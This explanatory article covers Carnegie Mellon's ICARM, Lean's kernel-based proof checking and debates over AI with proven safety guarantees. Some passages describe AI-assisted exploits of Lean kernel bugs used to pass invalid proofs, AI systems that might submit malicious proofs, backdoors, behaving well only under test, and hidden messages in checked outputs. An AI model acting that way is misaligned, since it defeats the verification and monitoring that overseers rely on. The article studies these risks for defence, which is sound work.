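# ICARM and the effort to build AI with proven safety guarantees

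## Machine-checked proof and the institute at Carnegie Mellon

The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM) is a research institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It helps mathematicians use artificial intelligence and proof assistants, which are programs for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check line by line. Separately, some AI researchers and funders, including the British government research agency ARIA, want AI systems or the software around them to come with machine-checkable proofs that a system will stay within stated limits. One family of these proposals is called guaranteed safe AI. The question here is whether the skills, libraries and tools that mathematicians build at places like ICARM could help with this effort.

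### How a proof assistant works

Journal proofs leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in. For a machine-checked proof, the author writes in a formal language and a program checks every step. Many mathematicians now use Lean, an open-source proof assistant. A community of volunteers maintains Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked, so new projects can build on existing work.

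Work in Lean goes in a fixed order. The user defines some objects, states a theorem about them, supplies a proof and has Lean check it. A very small example:

```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := by
  unfold double
  omega
```

The word `def` introduces a function, `double`, that adds a natural number to itself. The `theorem` line contains the statement that, for every natural number n, doubling n gives the same result as multiplying it by 2. Everything after `by` is the proof. The command `unfold double` replaces the name with its definition, which leaves n + n = 2 * n to prove. `omega`, a built-in procedure for arithmetic on whole numbers, then proves that equation.

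Lean users call such commands tactics. According to the Lean manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, each tactic produces a term, which is the proof written out in full in Lean's small core language, and a minimal kernel does nothing except check such terms. In the core language every statement is a type, roughly as "whole number" is a type in ordinary programming, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. The kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement. If a bug in `omega` made it produce a bad term, the two would not match and the kernel would reject the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that keeping the kernel small and separate gives users a comfortable editor and powerful automation without having to trust either.

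### What a reader still has to trust

A proof's validity therefore does not depend on its source. A student, a search program or a language model can propose one, and the kernel checks every proof the same way. Sean Welleck, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon, says in Johndrow's *From Proof to Program* that nobody knows whether the mathematics a language model produces is correct, but that Lean can check it automatically. Such a proof is a certificate, which is hard to find but easy to check. Someone who distrusts an AI system can still use it to search for the proof, and the safety proposals are meant to take advantage of this.

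Machine-checked proofs still require some trust. The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. It also distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. For an honest attempt, a mark in the editor and a listing of axioms are enough. The listing matters because a proof may depend on an added, unproved assumption or on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step. For a malicious attempt, the developers recommend a tool named comparator. The user first writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. Comparator then builds the candidate proof inside a sandbox, exports the finished term, runs it through the kernel outside the sandbox and confirms that the theorem proved is the one the user wrote. A later edition of the manual lists "unaligned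 AI" among the high-risk cases that call for this check. Even then, the user relies on Lean's logic, the kernel's code, comparator and its sandbox, and on having written the right statement.

Bugs in the kernel's code came to light in the summer of 2026. On 22 July Lean's release notes (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug made it possible to prove False, a statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows. Comparator blocked that attack. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple arithmetic rule. The proof was invalid and exploited a different kernel bug. According to the developers' timeline, reproduced in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan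 reduced the exploit to a short proof of False on 28 July, and a fix followed within an hour of the report. Lean's notes for that release (2026) acknowledge that comparator did not protect against this bug. An independent checker called nanoda did not share the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Lean's August notes (2026) list further repairs, some of them to bugs that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models.

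The most serious of these attacks needed specially crafted input, so a mathematician formalising a theorem in good faith had little to fear. But anyone accepting proofs from an AI system that might try to get an invalid proof past the checker must expect such input. AI systems are now good at finding these holes, which helps attackers or defenders, depending on who looks first. Independent checkers also help. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker for Lean written in Lean, with a proof that parts of the kernel are correct, and the work exposed one soundness bug.

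The list of things to trust is longer for software. A proof may be about a program's source code, but the program that runs is the output of a compiler and depends on a runtime and hardware. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the proved claim to hold in practice. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes bugs in the runtime beneath a Lean-verified compression program and in a part of the program that reads archive files.

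### A specification that a useless program can meet

No proof checker, however sound, can verify that a formal statement captures what its author wanted. For example, a specification for a program that sorts numbers might require only that, for any input list, the output list is in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The kernel would correctly accept a proof that the program meets the specification, even though the program doesn't sort anything.

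The specification must also require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with each number occurring as many times as before. Requiring only that the two lists contain the same numbers would allow a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, because every number in one list appears somewhere in the other. Together, the ordering and rearrangement conditions allow exactly one correct output for every list of numbers, and the specification then matches what people mean by sorting.

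This standard does not cover speed, however. A program that tries every ordering until it finds the sorted one is correct by this standard, but for a list of twenty numbers it might have to try more than two quintillion orderings. Sorting is also one of the easiest cases, because everyone agrees beforehand on the right answer.

### The institute

ICARM exists to bring these tools to working mathematicians. The idea goes back to a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The organisers announced the institute on 4 August 2025. That day its director, Jeremy Avigad, called the programme directors at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) "heroic" for getting it funded at all, in *Discussion* (2025), a thread Ballard opened on the Lean community's forum. Avigad is a professor of mathematics and philosophy at Carnegie Mellon. The institute's leadership also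 includes Welleck and Marijn Heule, who works on automated reasoning, in which programs search for proofs without human guidance.

Carnegie Mellon University's *New NSF Institute at CMU Will Help Mathematicians Harness AI* describes ICARM as a three-year pilot with additional support from the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science. NSF's award record, *Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics*, lists award 2425401 as running from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2028, with an estimated total of $6.6 million, of which $4.1 million has been committed so far. NSF's public announcement gave only a joint figure of more than $74 million for six mathematics institutes. ICARM is one of the smaller ones, at $2.2 million a year. Brown University's institute for computational mathematics received $16.5 million for five years, or $3.3 million a year, according to the university's *National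 Science Foundation renews Brown's national mathematics institute with $16.5 million* (2025).

ICARM mainly brings people together and gives them technical help. It held its inaugural workshop, "Lean for PDEs", in October 2025 with the Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute in Berkeley. Scientists use partial differential equations (PDEs) to model heat and fluid flow. Roberts (2026), in *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*, reports that the workshop paired PDE specialists with people who knew how to write mathematics in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, said that he and a PDE expert could together write code that neither could have written alone. ICARM also hosts research visits and employs "innovation engineers", who help mathematicians with the technology. Its two-week summer schools combine training with projects and normally have 25 to 45 participants,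 according to ICARM's *Summer Schools*.

In February 2026 the institute hosted a public discussion of First Proof, a set of ten research problems that eleven mathematicians had solved but not yet published. They invited AI developers to try their systems on the problems, and Google DeepMind's proving agent Aletheia got six right. Ballard said the only seemingly credible attempt from outside the major laboratories came from a participant who had used an AI agent to formalise his solution, and doubted that this attempt would have happened without Lean.

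### The sphere-packing episode

That same winter, a project close to the institute showed how AI provers could affect this kind of work. The sphere-packing problem is to find the densest arrangement of identical balls in a space of a given dimension. Maryna Viazovska solved it for dimension 8 and then, with collaborators, for dimension 24, and received the Fields Medal in 2022. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) recounts that Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student in Lausanne and now a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, met Viazovska in early 2024 and began to formalise the 8-dimensional proof. He and his colleagues wrote a blueprint, a detailed informal version of the argument, to guide the Lean code. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* adds that they split the proof into small tasks, which volunteers from the Lean community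 could reserve.

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* (2026) recounts that the team accepted AI-written contributions and revised them to its own standards, and that members used Anthropic's Claude to refine their code. The start-up Math Inc., one of the companies that approached the team, contributed in November 2025 and then went silent. Early in 2026, Hariharan learned that the company's agent, Gauss, had completed the whole formal proof.

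Auguste Poiroux, who helped launch Math Inc., told Scientific American that the company had been too small to improve its system and work on the project at the same time. It later tried the 8-dimensional proof as a test, he said, and the complete result came as a surprise. For dimension 24, Poiroux said, Gauss received only the published paper and turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. That is an impressive translation, but it builds on the 8-dimensional result, and Avigad credits the success in dimension 8 to almost two years of planning and scaffolding by people. Math Inc.'s own announcement, *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), uses the word "helped" to describe Gauss's role.

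Avigad called the finished formalisation "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The participants had wanted to understand the argument better and to build libraries that others could use, but AI-written proofs tend to be verbose and to serve only the task at hand. If people thought the project was finished, nobody would have a reason to clean up the code. Math Inc. agreed to share the credit and help revise the code, and by March Avigad was cautiously optimistic.

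This judgement depends on the theorem already being beyond doubt. Engineers do not know in advance whether a controller can ever issue a dangerous command, so even an ugly proof that settles the question is very useful. The complaint about verbosity applies better to engineering. When engineers change their software, somebody has to repair the proof, and a proof written for a single occasion contains little that can be reused.

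### Avigad on AI and auditable reasons

Avigad separates worries about the future of mathematicians from worries about AI in general. One of his general worries is whether it is wise to entrust lives to systems "whose behaviors we can't control and don't understand". He calls mathematics "at least part of the solution", because it lets people put precise questions to an AI system and demand justification that they can check independently.

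Avigad (2025) makes the fuller argument in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, where he imagines a mayor asking ChatGPT to design a bridge. A pretty picture requires no mathematics, but the builders need measurements and tolerances, and the council has to say how much traffic the bridge should carry. Because a collapse would be disastrous, engineers will also want to see the calculations and check them with software they choose themselves. As with a proof checker, the AI system finds an answer that others can verify without trusting the system. Avigad says this defence of mathematics does not go far enough. The town must also decide whether to favour cars or pedestrians and which residents may suffer from the bridge's position, and people often do not know what they want until they have reasoned about it together. He thinks mathematics matters most in that reasoning, as a shared language for costs,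 likelihoods and consequences. He fears that people will skip it and accept the "oracular conclusions" of AI.

None of this is a proposal for proving AI systems safe. An engineer who audits the bridge calculation learns whether the bridge will stand, but not what the AI system will do with the next request. The mayor's town also has the same difficulty as the sorting program, on a larger scale, because fairness to the residents is harder to write down than the load a bridge must bear.

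By August, Avigad's *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) had shifted the concern to the direction of the field. Avigad wrote that the race to have language models settle famous conjectures was "sucking the air out of the room", at the expense of curated libraries, proof assistants and symbolic tools such as SAT solvers, which search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical constraints. Engineers also use these tools to verify hardware and software, and Heule's research includes such verification.

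ICARM itself has kept to mathematics. Carnegie Mellon's launch announcement, NSF's current description of the institute and Avigad's essays announce no ICARM project on AI safety or software verification. The launch announcement does mention that formal methods help ensure that software performs correctly, but Avigad says there that the institute will focus on "the mathematical components of these tasks". A broader group of mathematicians has since gone a little further. Thirty-two of them, from universities, government and industry, met at Harvard in October 2026, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) includes AI safety among the purposes for which they want lasting partnerships with companies and government agencies. A separate recommendation calls for reusable formal libraries, guided by subject experts, to supplement existing mathematical practice.

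## The theoretical case for AI with proven safety, and the objections to it

Some safety researchers want a permanent check that lets no program run and no action go ahead without a proof that it stays within stated limits. This goes further than auditing a single answer, such as the calculations for Avigad's bridge. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) presents the most sweeping version of the proposal. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto.

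### Running only what carries a proof

Their argument starts from computer security, where designers assume an opponent who looks for every weakness. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual work, to hack as well as the best human hackers. An AGI could find flaws that testers missed, and it could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people guarding a system. But if a proof correctly establishes that no input makes a machine take a forbidden action, even a more intelligent attacker could not find such an input. People need to understand the specification and the checker but not the proof itself, and a checker for the Metamath proof system takes only about 300 lines of Python.

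Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that it will meet a given specification when run. The receiving computer checks the proof and refuses to run the program if the check fails. Necula had modest properties in mind, such as type safety, which means a program applies each operation only to the right kind of data. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to whatever safety standards society agrees on.

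A computer that skips the check would defeat the scheme, so they also call for provably compliant hardware, which cannot run code that lacks a valid proof. Provable contracts extend the idea to physical actions. Secure hardware in a drone or a DNA synthesiser checks that an action obeys the rules before the device carries it out. In their example, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips running it, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack would have to get past all of them. A contract could be as simple as a chip that stops working unless a regulator keeps sending it fresh cryptographic tokens, which would give the regulator an off switch.

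Large neural networks fit badly into this plan, and Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the proven programs to be networks. They value networks for learning, because training can improve a network through many small adjustments that reduce its errors, while a search through all possible Python programs cannot be guided this way. Once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, ordinary software can run it just as well. A language model might write that software and its proof directly, or a second AI system could extract the algorithm from the trained network using mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI system may need to be at AGI level before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late.

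### Is it the only path?

The paper's subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". The authors base this claim on Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, the authors conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may find.

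That conclusion goes too far. If no proof exists, the theorem implies only that some structure satisfying the axioms violates the property, and that structure need not be the real machine. For example, if the axioms omit the fact that a certain door is always locked, the violation may occur only in a hypothetical building where the door is open. A complete description of a finite machine removes this difficulty in principle, because checking every state would show whether the property holds. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with nearly 2,500 digits, so a proof may exist that no one ever finds.

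A sympathetic blog review, *Provably Safe AI* (2023), points out that people may ask for a stricter property than they need, in which case a missing proof doesn't show whether the system is dangerous. The reviewer also notes that training a new network means running an unproven network on powerful chips, which the plan seems to forbid. A possible solution is to prove that nothing can leave the training run except through the verification process. The reviewer still gives the strategy roughly a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the world coordinates to require it.

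Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument for making proofs explicit. A clever adversary can manufacture evidence of safety and manipulate people's beliefs, but cannot make a false theorem true. This is a good reason to prefer a proof to a test result wherever a proof is feasible. The proof still needs a sound checker, as the Lean kernel bugs showed.

### World model, specification and verifier

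*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a more qualified case. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They see guaranteed safe AI as part of a portfolio that includes testing and interpretability, and acknowledge that there may be other ways to get quantitative guarantees.

They think testing alone is inadequate for dangerous systems, because it can show that a fault exists but not that none remains. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, and users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Someone may also have planted a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect, or the AI system may recognise a test and behave well only then. Even an accurate test record is a reliable guide only while conditions stay the same. A self-driving car may cover a million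 miles without trouble and then become less safe because human drivers have learned to drive aggressively around it.

Guaranteed safe AI has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system, or a particular output from it, meets the specification relative to the world model. Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, but people usually care about the effects of those outputs.

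For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the vehicle's parts, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other people. The specification would be a rulebook that ranks its rules, since avoiding a collision matters more than staying in lane. The car would also have a backup system with a smaller set of core rules, for situations the main model doesn't cover.

Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options:

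| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model; assumptions are implicit in the training data | Level 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
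| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read |

The authors want a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, a finite search comes with a bound on how much it has left uncovered, and at level 9 the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. One system can mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser models of society. But a high level in one column cannot make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 proof about a black-box simulator rigorously establishes a result about the simulator, but the simulator may misrepresent the world.

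### When the world model is wrong

A small calculation, offered purely as an illustration, shows how much this matters. Suppose a proof bounds the chance of harm at one in a million, provided that the world model is right, and suppose the model has a 1% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, nothing rules out harm, so the safe assumption is that harm follows:

chance of harm ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

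The overall bound is about 1%. Improving the proof to one in a billion would barely change that, because almost all the risk comes from the model. Many modelling errors are harmless, but an AI system that searches for the best-looking plan may choose one that looks good *because* the model is wrong, so nobody can count on the errors being harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula for errors over time. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy with a proof of safety stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps and 37% for a thousand. One remedy is to approve a system for a short period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

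Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof relative to a world model still requires somebody to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time analysing threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also propose to build uncertainty into the model. It can assign weights to several rival descriptions of the world when people can estimate the probabilities. When they can't, it can allow a whole range of behaviour, and the verifier must prove safety for every case in the range.

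Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) calls such a model a sound over-approximation. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is imprecise, but it can still be true, and that may be all a safety proof needs. The drawback is that such a model can force a system to be very cautious. If the model allows for any pedestrian leaping into the road at any moment, a car may be provably safe only when parked. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that over-approximations could be both sound and informative enough to be useful "risible".

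The other part of the reply is to monitor the system after deployment. A run-time monitor compares observations with the model's predictions, and if they diverge, a simpler and more trustworthy controller takes over from the advanced one. This backup is needed because some systems, such as a car at speed, can't safely be switched off. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier looks about two steps ahead and checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety from there, so it never has to show that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely.

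Hatfield-Dodds likes run-time monitoring but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, but this one depends on the world model, and the monitor checks for signs that the model has failed. In the illustration above, a monitor and backup that prevented harm in nine out of ten model failures would cut the overall risk from about 1% to about 0.1%. But the "nine out of ten" would have to come from testing and experience, so the final figure would be an empirical estimate based partly on a proof. A monitor also can't prevent harm that is complete before any sensor shows a discrepancy.

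Recent work on world models supports both sides to some degree. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions and can persist when the model updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic, proposing that agents learn a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version together, and pointing to methods that measure the error between the two. A measured error would be much better than the guessed 1% in the illustration, at least under the conditions in which it was measured.

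### Specifying harm to people

A specification for a sorting program needs only two conditions to rule out useless answers, but one for "do not harm anyone" needs far more, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable stand-in for harm may track it well in ordinary circumstances but stop doing so once an AI system optimises for the stand-in. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a detailed model of what its readers might do with the advice.

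The main reply is to seek narrower guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Ammann suggests marking certain states of a system as forbidden and proving that the system reaches its goal without entering them. People can inspect and dispute such a specification, and AI systems can help by finding cases it handles badly. Ammann does not think the approach can produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. The approach suits areas with well-established science, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

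A dispute over DNA synthesis shows how the demand for proof can be narrowed. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said that this amounted to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied under Ammann's post that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. This specification is feasible and probably useful, but it is much narrower than the 2023 wording, because the board would judge which sequences are harmless and the proof would not cover that judgement.

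Ammann's more ambitious idea is to check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, by modelling how each one interacts with every protein on the cell's surface. The method would wrongly reject some gene therapies, and Ammann says it is beyond current capabilities. It also addresses only viral entry into cells. The DNA-screening example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* covers toxic chemicals as well as pathogens, and a toxin does not have to enter cells the way a virus does.

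Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that proven safety is feasible, but current or near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important. This is a reasonable criticism of the literature as a whole, although, as he says, the two claims often come from different people. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together still provide a great deal of protection, especially for power, water and computer systems. Ammann also limits the case to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro's argument was meant to hold however intelligent the system became.

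### Proofs about a physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that the physical world rarely fits into one. For example, engineers had a guarantee that the Perseverance lander's onboard software would run as designed, but no proof covered the landing or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson adds that a physical model needs detailed data about the starting conditions, and that it is hard to confirm that a machine is the one described in the proof.

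Part of his criticism targets a promise of zero failures. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied to the post that the 2024 framework makes no such promise, since it allows specifications that include probabilities. Ammann argues that a range of starting conditions will often be enough, because the proof may only need to show that some quantity stays below a limit. Cryptographic methods can tie a certificate to a particular system, but Ammann accepts that people must then trust the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest devices that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them, and list a provable model of tamper detection as an unsolved problem. Such protection is needed because attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips they run on.

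Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a safety proof has to cover every route open to an attacker, using a model that people can audit. The attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose a route through the parts of the world that are easiest to predict. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda but says that they "remain challenging to construct".

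Dickson expected AI to help with finding proofs, but much less with modelling and specification. The sphere-packing proofs by the AI system Gauss suggest that the prediction about proofs was right. Ammann hopes AI assistants will draft formal models for experts to audit, much as coding assistants draft programs.

### Networks too large to analyse

Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, and Hatfield-Dodds calls formal reasoning about them "completely intractable". Treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the mathematics, but the result would no longer describe the program that runs. Omohundro agrees that existing methods for proving bounds on simple networks are unlikely to be practical for current large models, and Ammann largely agrees.

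They propose checking the network's outputs instead of verifying the network itself. The AI system can use any method to produce a solution, but a gatekeeper between the system and the world lets the solution through only if it comes with a proof that it meets the specification.

This avoids the intractable problem, though a correct answer could still contain a hidden message or some other unwanted influence. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only acceptable one. The AI system can then only give that answer or decline, and this choice conveys at most one bit of information. The complete specification for sorting allows only one answer, but few practical tasks do. Where uniqueness is impractical to require, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice of answer could carry. If a task had 1,024 acceptable answers, for example, the choice among them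 could carry ten bits. A commenter pointed out that the time an answer takes could also carry information.

Much useful work does not come in a form that a gatekeeper can check. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable tasks would allow such proofs, and Ammann's post gives no estimate. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can replace machine learning at the things machine learning does best, which is a problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's hope of translating networks into checkable programs. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks an AI system confined to answering questions would not stay confined, because a user could repeatedly ask it for the best next action and feed the answers to a robot. Gatekeepers on robots would stop this only if every capable robot had one, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want global hardware standards.

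### Rice's theorem and the programs a gatekeeper refuses

Another objection rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the theorem to an AI model whose outputs a judge accepts or rejects. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the 2024 paper's proof as part of a broader argument.

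If a procedure could always tell whether a program will ever issue a forbidden command, it could also tell whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do. For any program M and any input, a new program can simulate M on that input and issue the forbidden command only if the simulation finishes. The new program is unsafe exactly when M finishes, so checking its safety would reveal whether M stops.

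The theorem doesn't rule out the gatekeeper, because the gatekeeper doesn't have to determine for every program whether it is safe. It accepts programs that come with a valid safety proof and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. Engineers can also design programs from the start to make their safety easier to prove.

Newer results concern what such a gatekeeper must refuse. The theorem in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is specifically about gatekeeping for AI agents. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a similar limit from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Individual cases can contain more information than a fixed formal system can handle, and extra computing power does not remove this limit.

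*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a 2025 preprint by Panigrahy and Sharan, considers a verifier that may abstain but never makes a false claim. It constructs a program that queries the verifier about the program's own behavior. If the verifier declares that the program has the desired property, the program violates that property. Otherwise, the program satisfies it. An accurate verifier can therefore never endorse the program, so the program has the property. A person who trusts the verifier can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program has the property, which the verifier cannot declare.

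These theorems show that a sound gatekeeper will reject some safe programs, not that it will accept an unsafe one, and the program in the preprint serves only as a counterexample. The practical effect depends on how often the gatekeeper rejects software that people want and how much work it takes to supply the missing proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to disregard expensive safety measures.

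## Experiments with verified software and AI-written proofs

### HACMS and the attackers on board

In the best-known field test of verified software, professional hackers attacked the computer systems of drones and a helicopter. The test was part of the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran in three 18-month phases. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is largely the agency's own account of the programme.

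The hackers first spent six weeks with the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could connect to a quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then steer the copter themselves.

The researchers replaced much of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code. They proved that the code is memory-safe, which rules out a large class of attacks that read or write outside the memory a program should use. They also proved that the copter drops any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that it eventually acts on any valid message it receives. The hackers then had another six weeks and all the source code and design documents, but could not break in by radio.

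The second phase comes closer to the AI safety proposals. The engineers divided the copter's mission computer into two partitions using seL4, a small operating-system kernel that its developers had proved correct. (An operating system's kernel is the core that controls access to the machine, and is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel.) One partition held the proven code, and the other ran ordinary Linux and an unverified camera program. This time the hackers were given administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so they could run any program there. They wrecked the camera program during a flight, but they could not get out of the partition or interfere with the flight. Boeing configured its Little Bird helicopter, which can carry two pilots, in a similar way, and the hackers failed there too.

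An untrusted AI system could replace the camera program in this design. Nobody would have to analyse the system, because the proof concerns the partition around it. The copter could fly without the camera program, but people want to act on an AI system's answers, so those answers have to leave the partition. A separate check on actions helps with this problem. In the third phase, the team gave both aircraft a geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the vehicle within a permitted area. The geofence worked on the helicopter even when a disloyal mechanic or a camera supplier had planted malware, though staying inside an area is an unusually easy safety rule to write down.

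The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly and excluded attackers with physical access. Radio jamming could still stop messages from arriving. The hackers' failure shows only that human experts did not succeed in a fixed number of weeks. AI systems have since become very good at hacking. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals on cybersecurity, mentions that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

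### What a proof used to cost

According to the same call, verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, gives a slightly lower total of about 25 person-years, which includes design, documentation and much new research. According to the group's line count, the 9,300 lines also include code that the original proof did not cover. The team verified 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, but not the start-up code or the 600 lines of assembly language.

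According to Fisher and colleagues, the team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and nine improving its proof tools. Dividing the 7,500 verified lines by the 11 person-years of proof work gives about 680 lines per person-year, twice the rate that ARIA's figures imply. Even at this rate, a million lines would take almost 1,500 person-years if the effort grew only in proportion to the code.

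Part of the effort went into the specification. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, is correct if the translated program behaves as the source program should. Fisher and colleagues point out that a kernel has no such short specification. Kernels are also hard to split into independent pieces. CompCert, a verified C compiler, works in more than ten passes, and its author could prove each one correct separately.

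Changes also took a lot of work. When seL4's developers added a new kind of single-use permission, they changed less than 5% of the code but spent about a person-year repairing the proof. Fisher and colleagues recommend writing code and proof together and verifying only the parts that security depends on.

### The vericoding benchmark

AI systems that write the proofs could change these costs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested such systems on short programs in *A benchmark for vericoding*. Most of the team worked at the Beneficial AI Foundation, Max Tegmark's organisation. In vericoding, an AI system receives a formal specification and must write a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification.

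In one task, the model must write a function that adds two numbers written as lists of binary digits. It must also prove that the result contains only zeros and ones and that its value is the sum of the two inputs.

A model succeeded if the proof checker accepted its answer and a separate script found no sign of cheating. The script looked for commands that switch the checker off, such as `sorry` in Lean, and the set-up prevented models from rewriting the specification. After a failure, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in all. Nine models took part, with no special training for the task:

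| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

ARIA's call quotes the first column as the success rate of off-the-shelf models, but no single model did that well. Of the benchmark's 12,504 specifications, about 10,900 passed the quality checks. The table leaves out about 4,000 of those, which are Lean tasks with weaker specifications.

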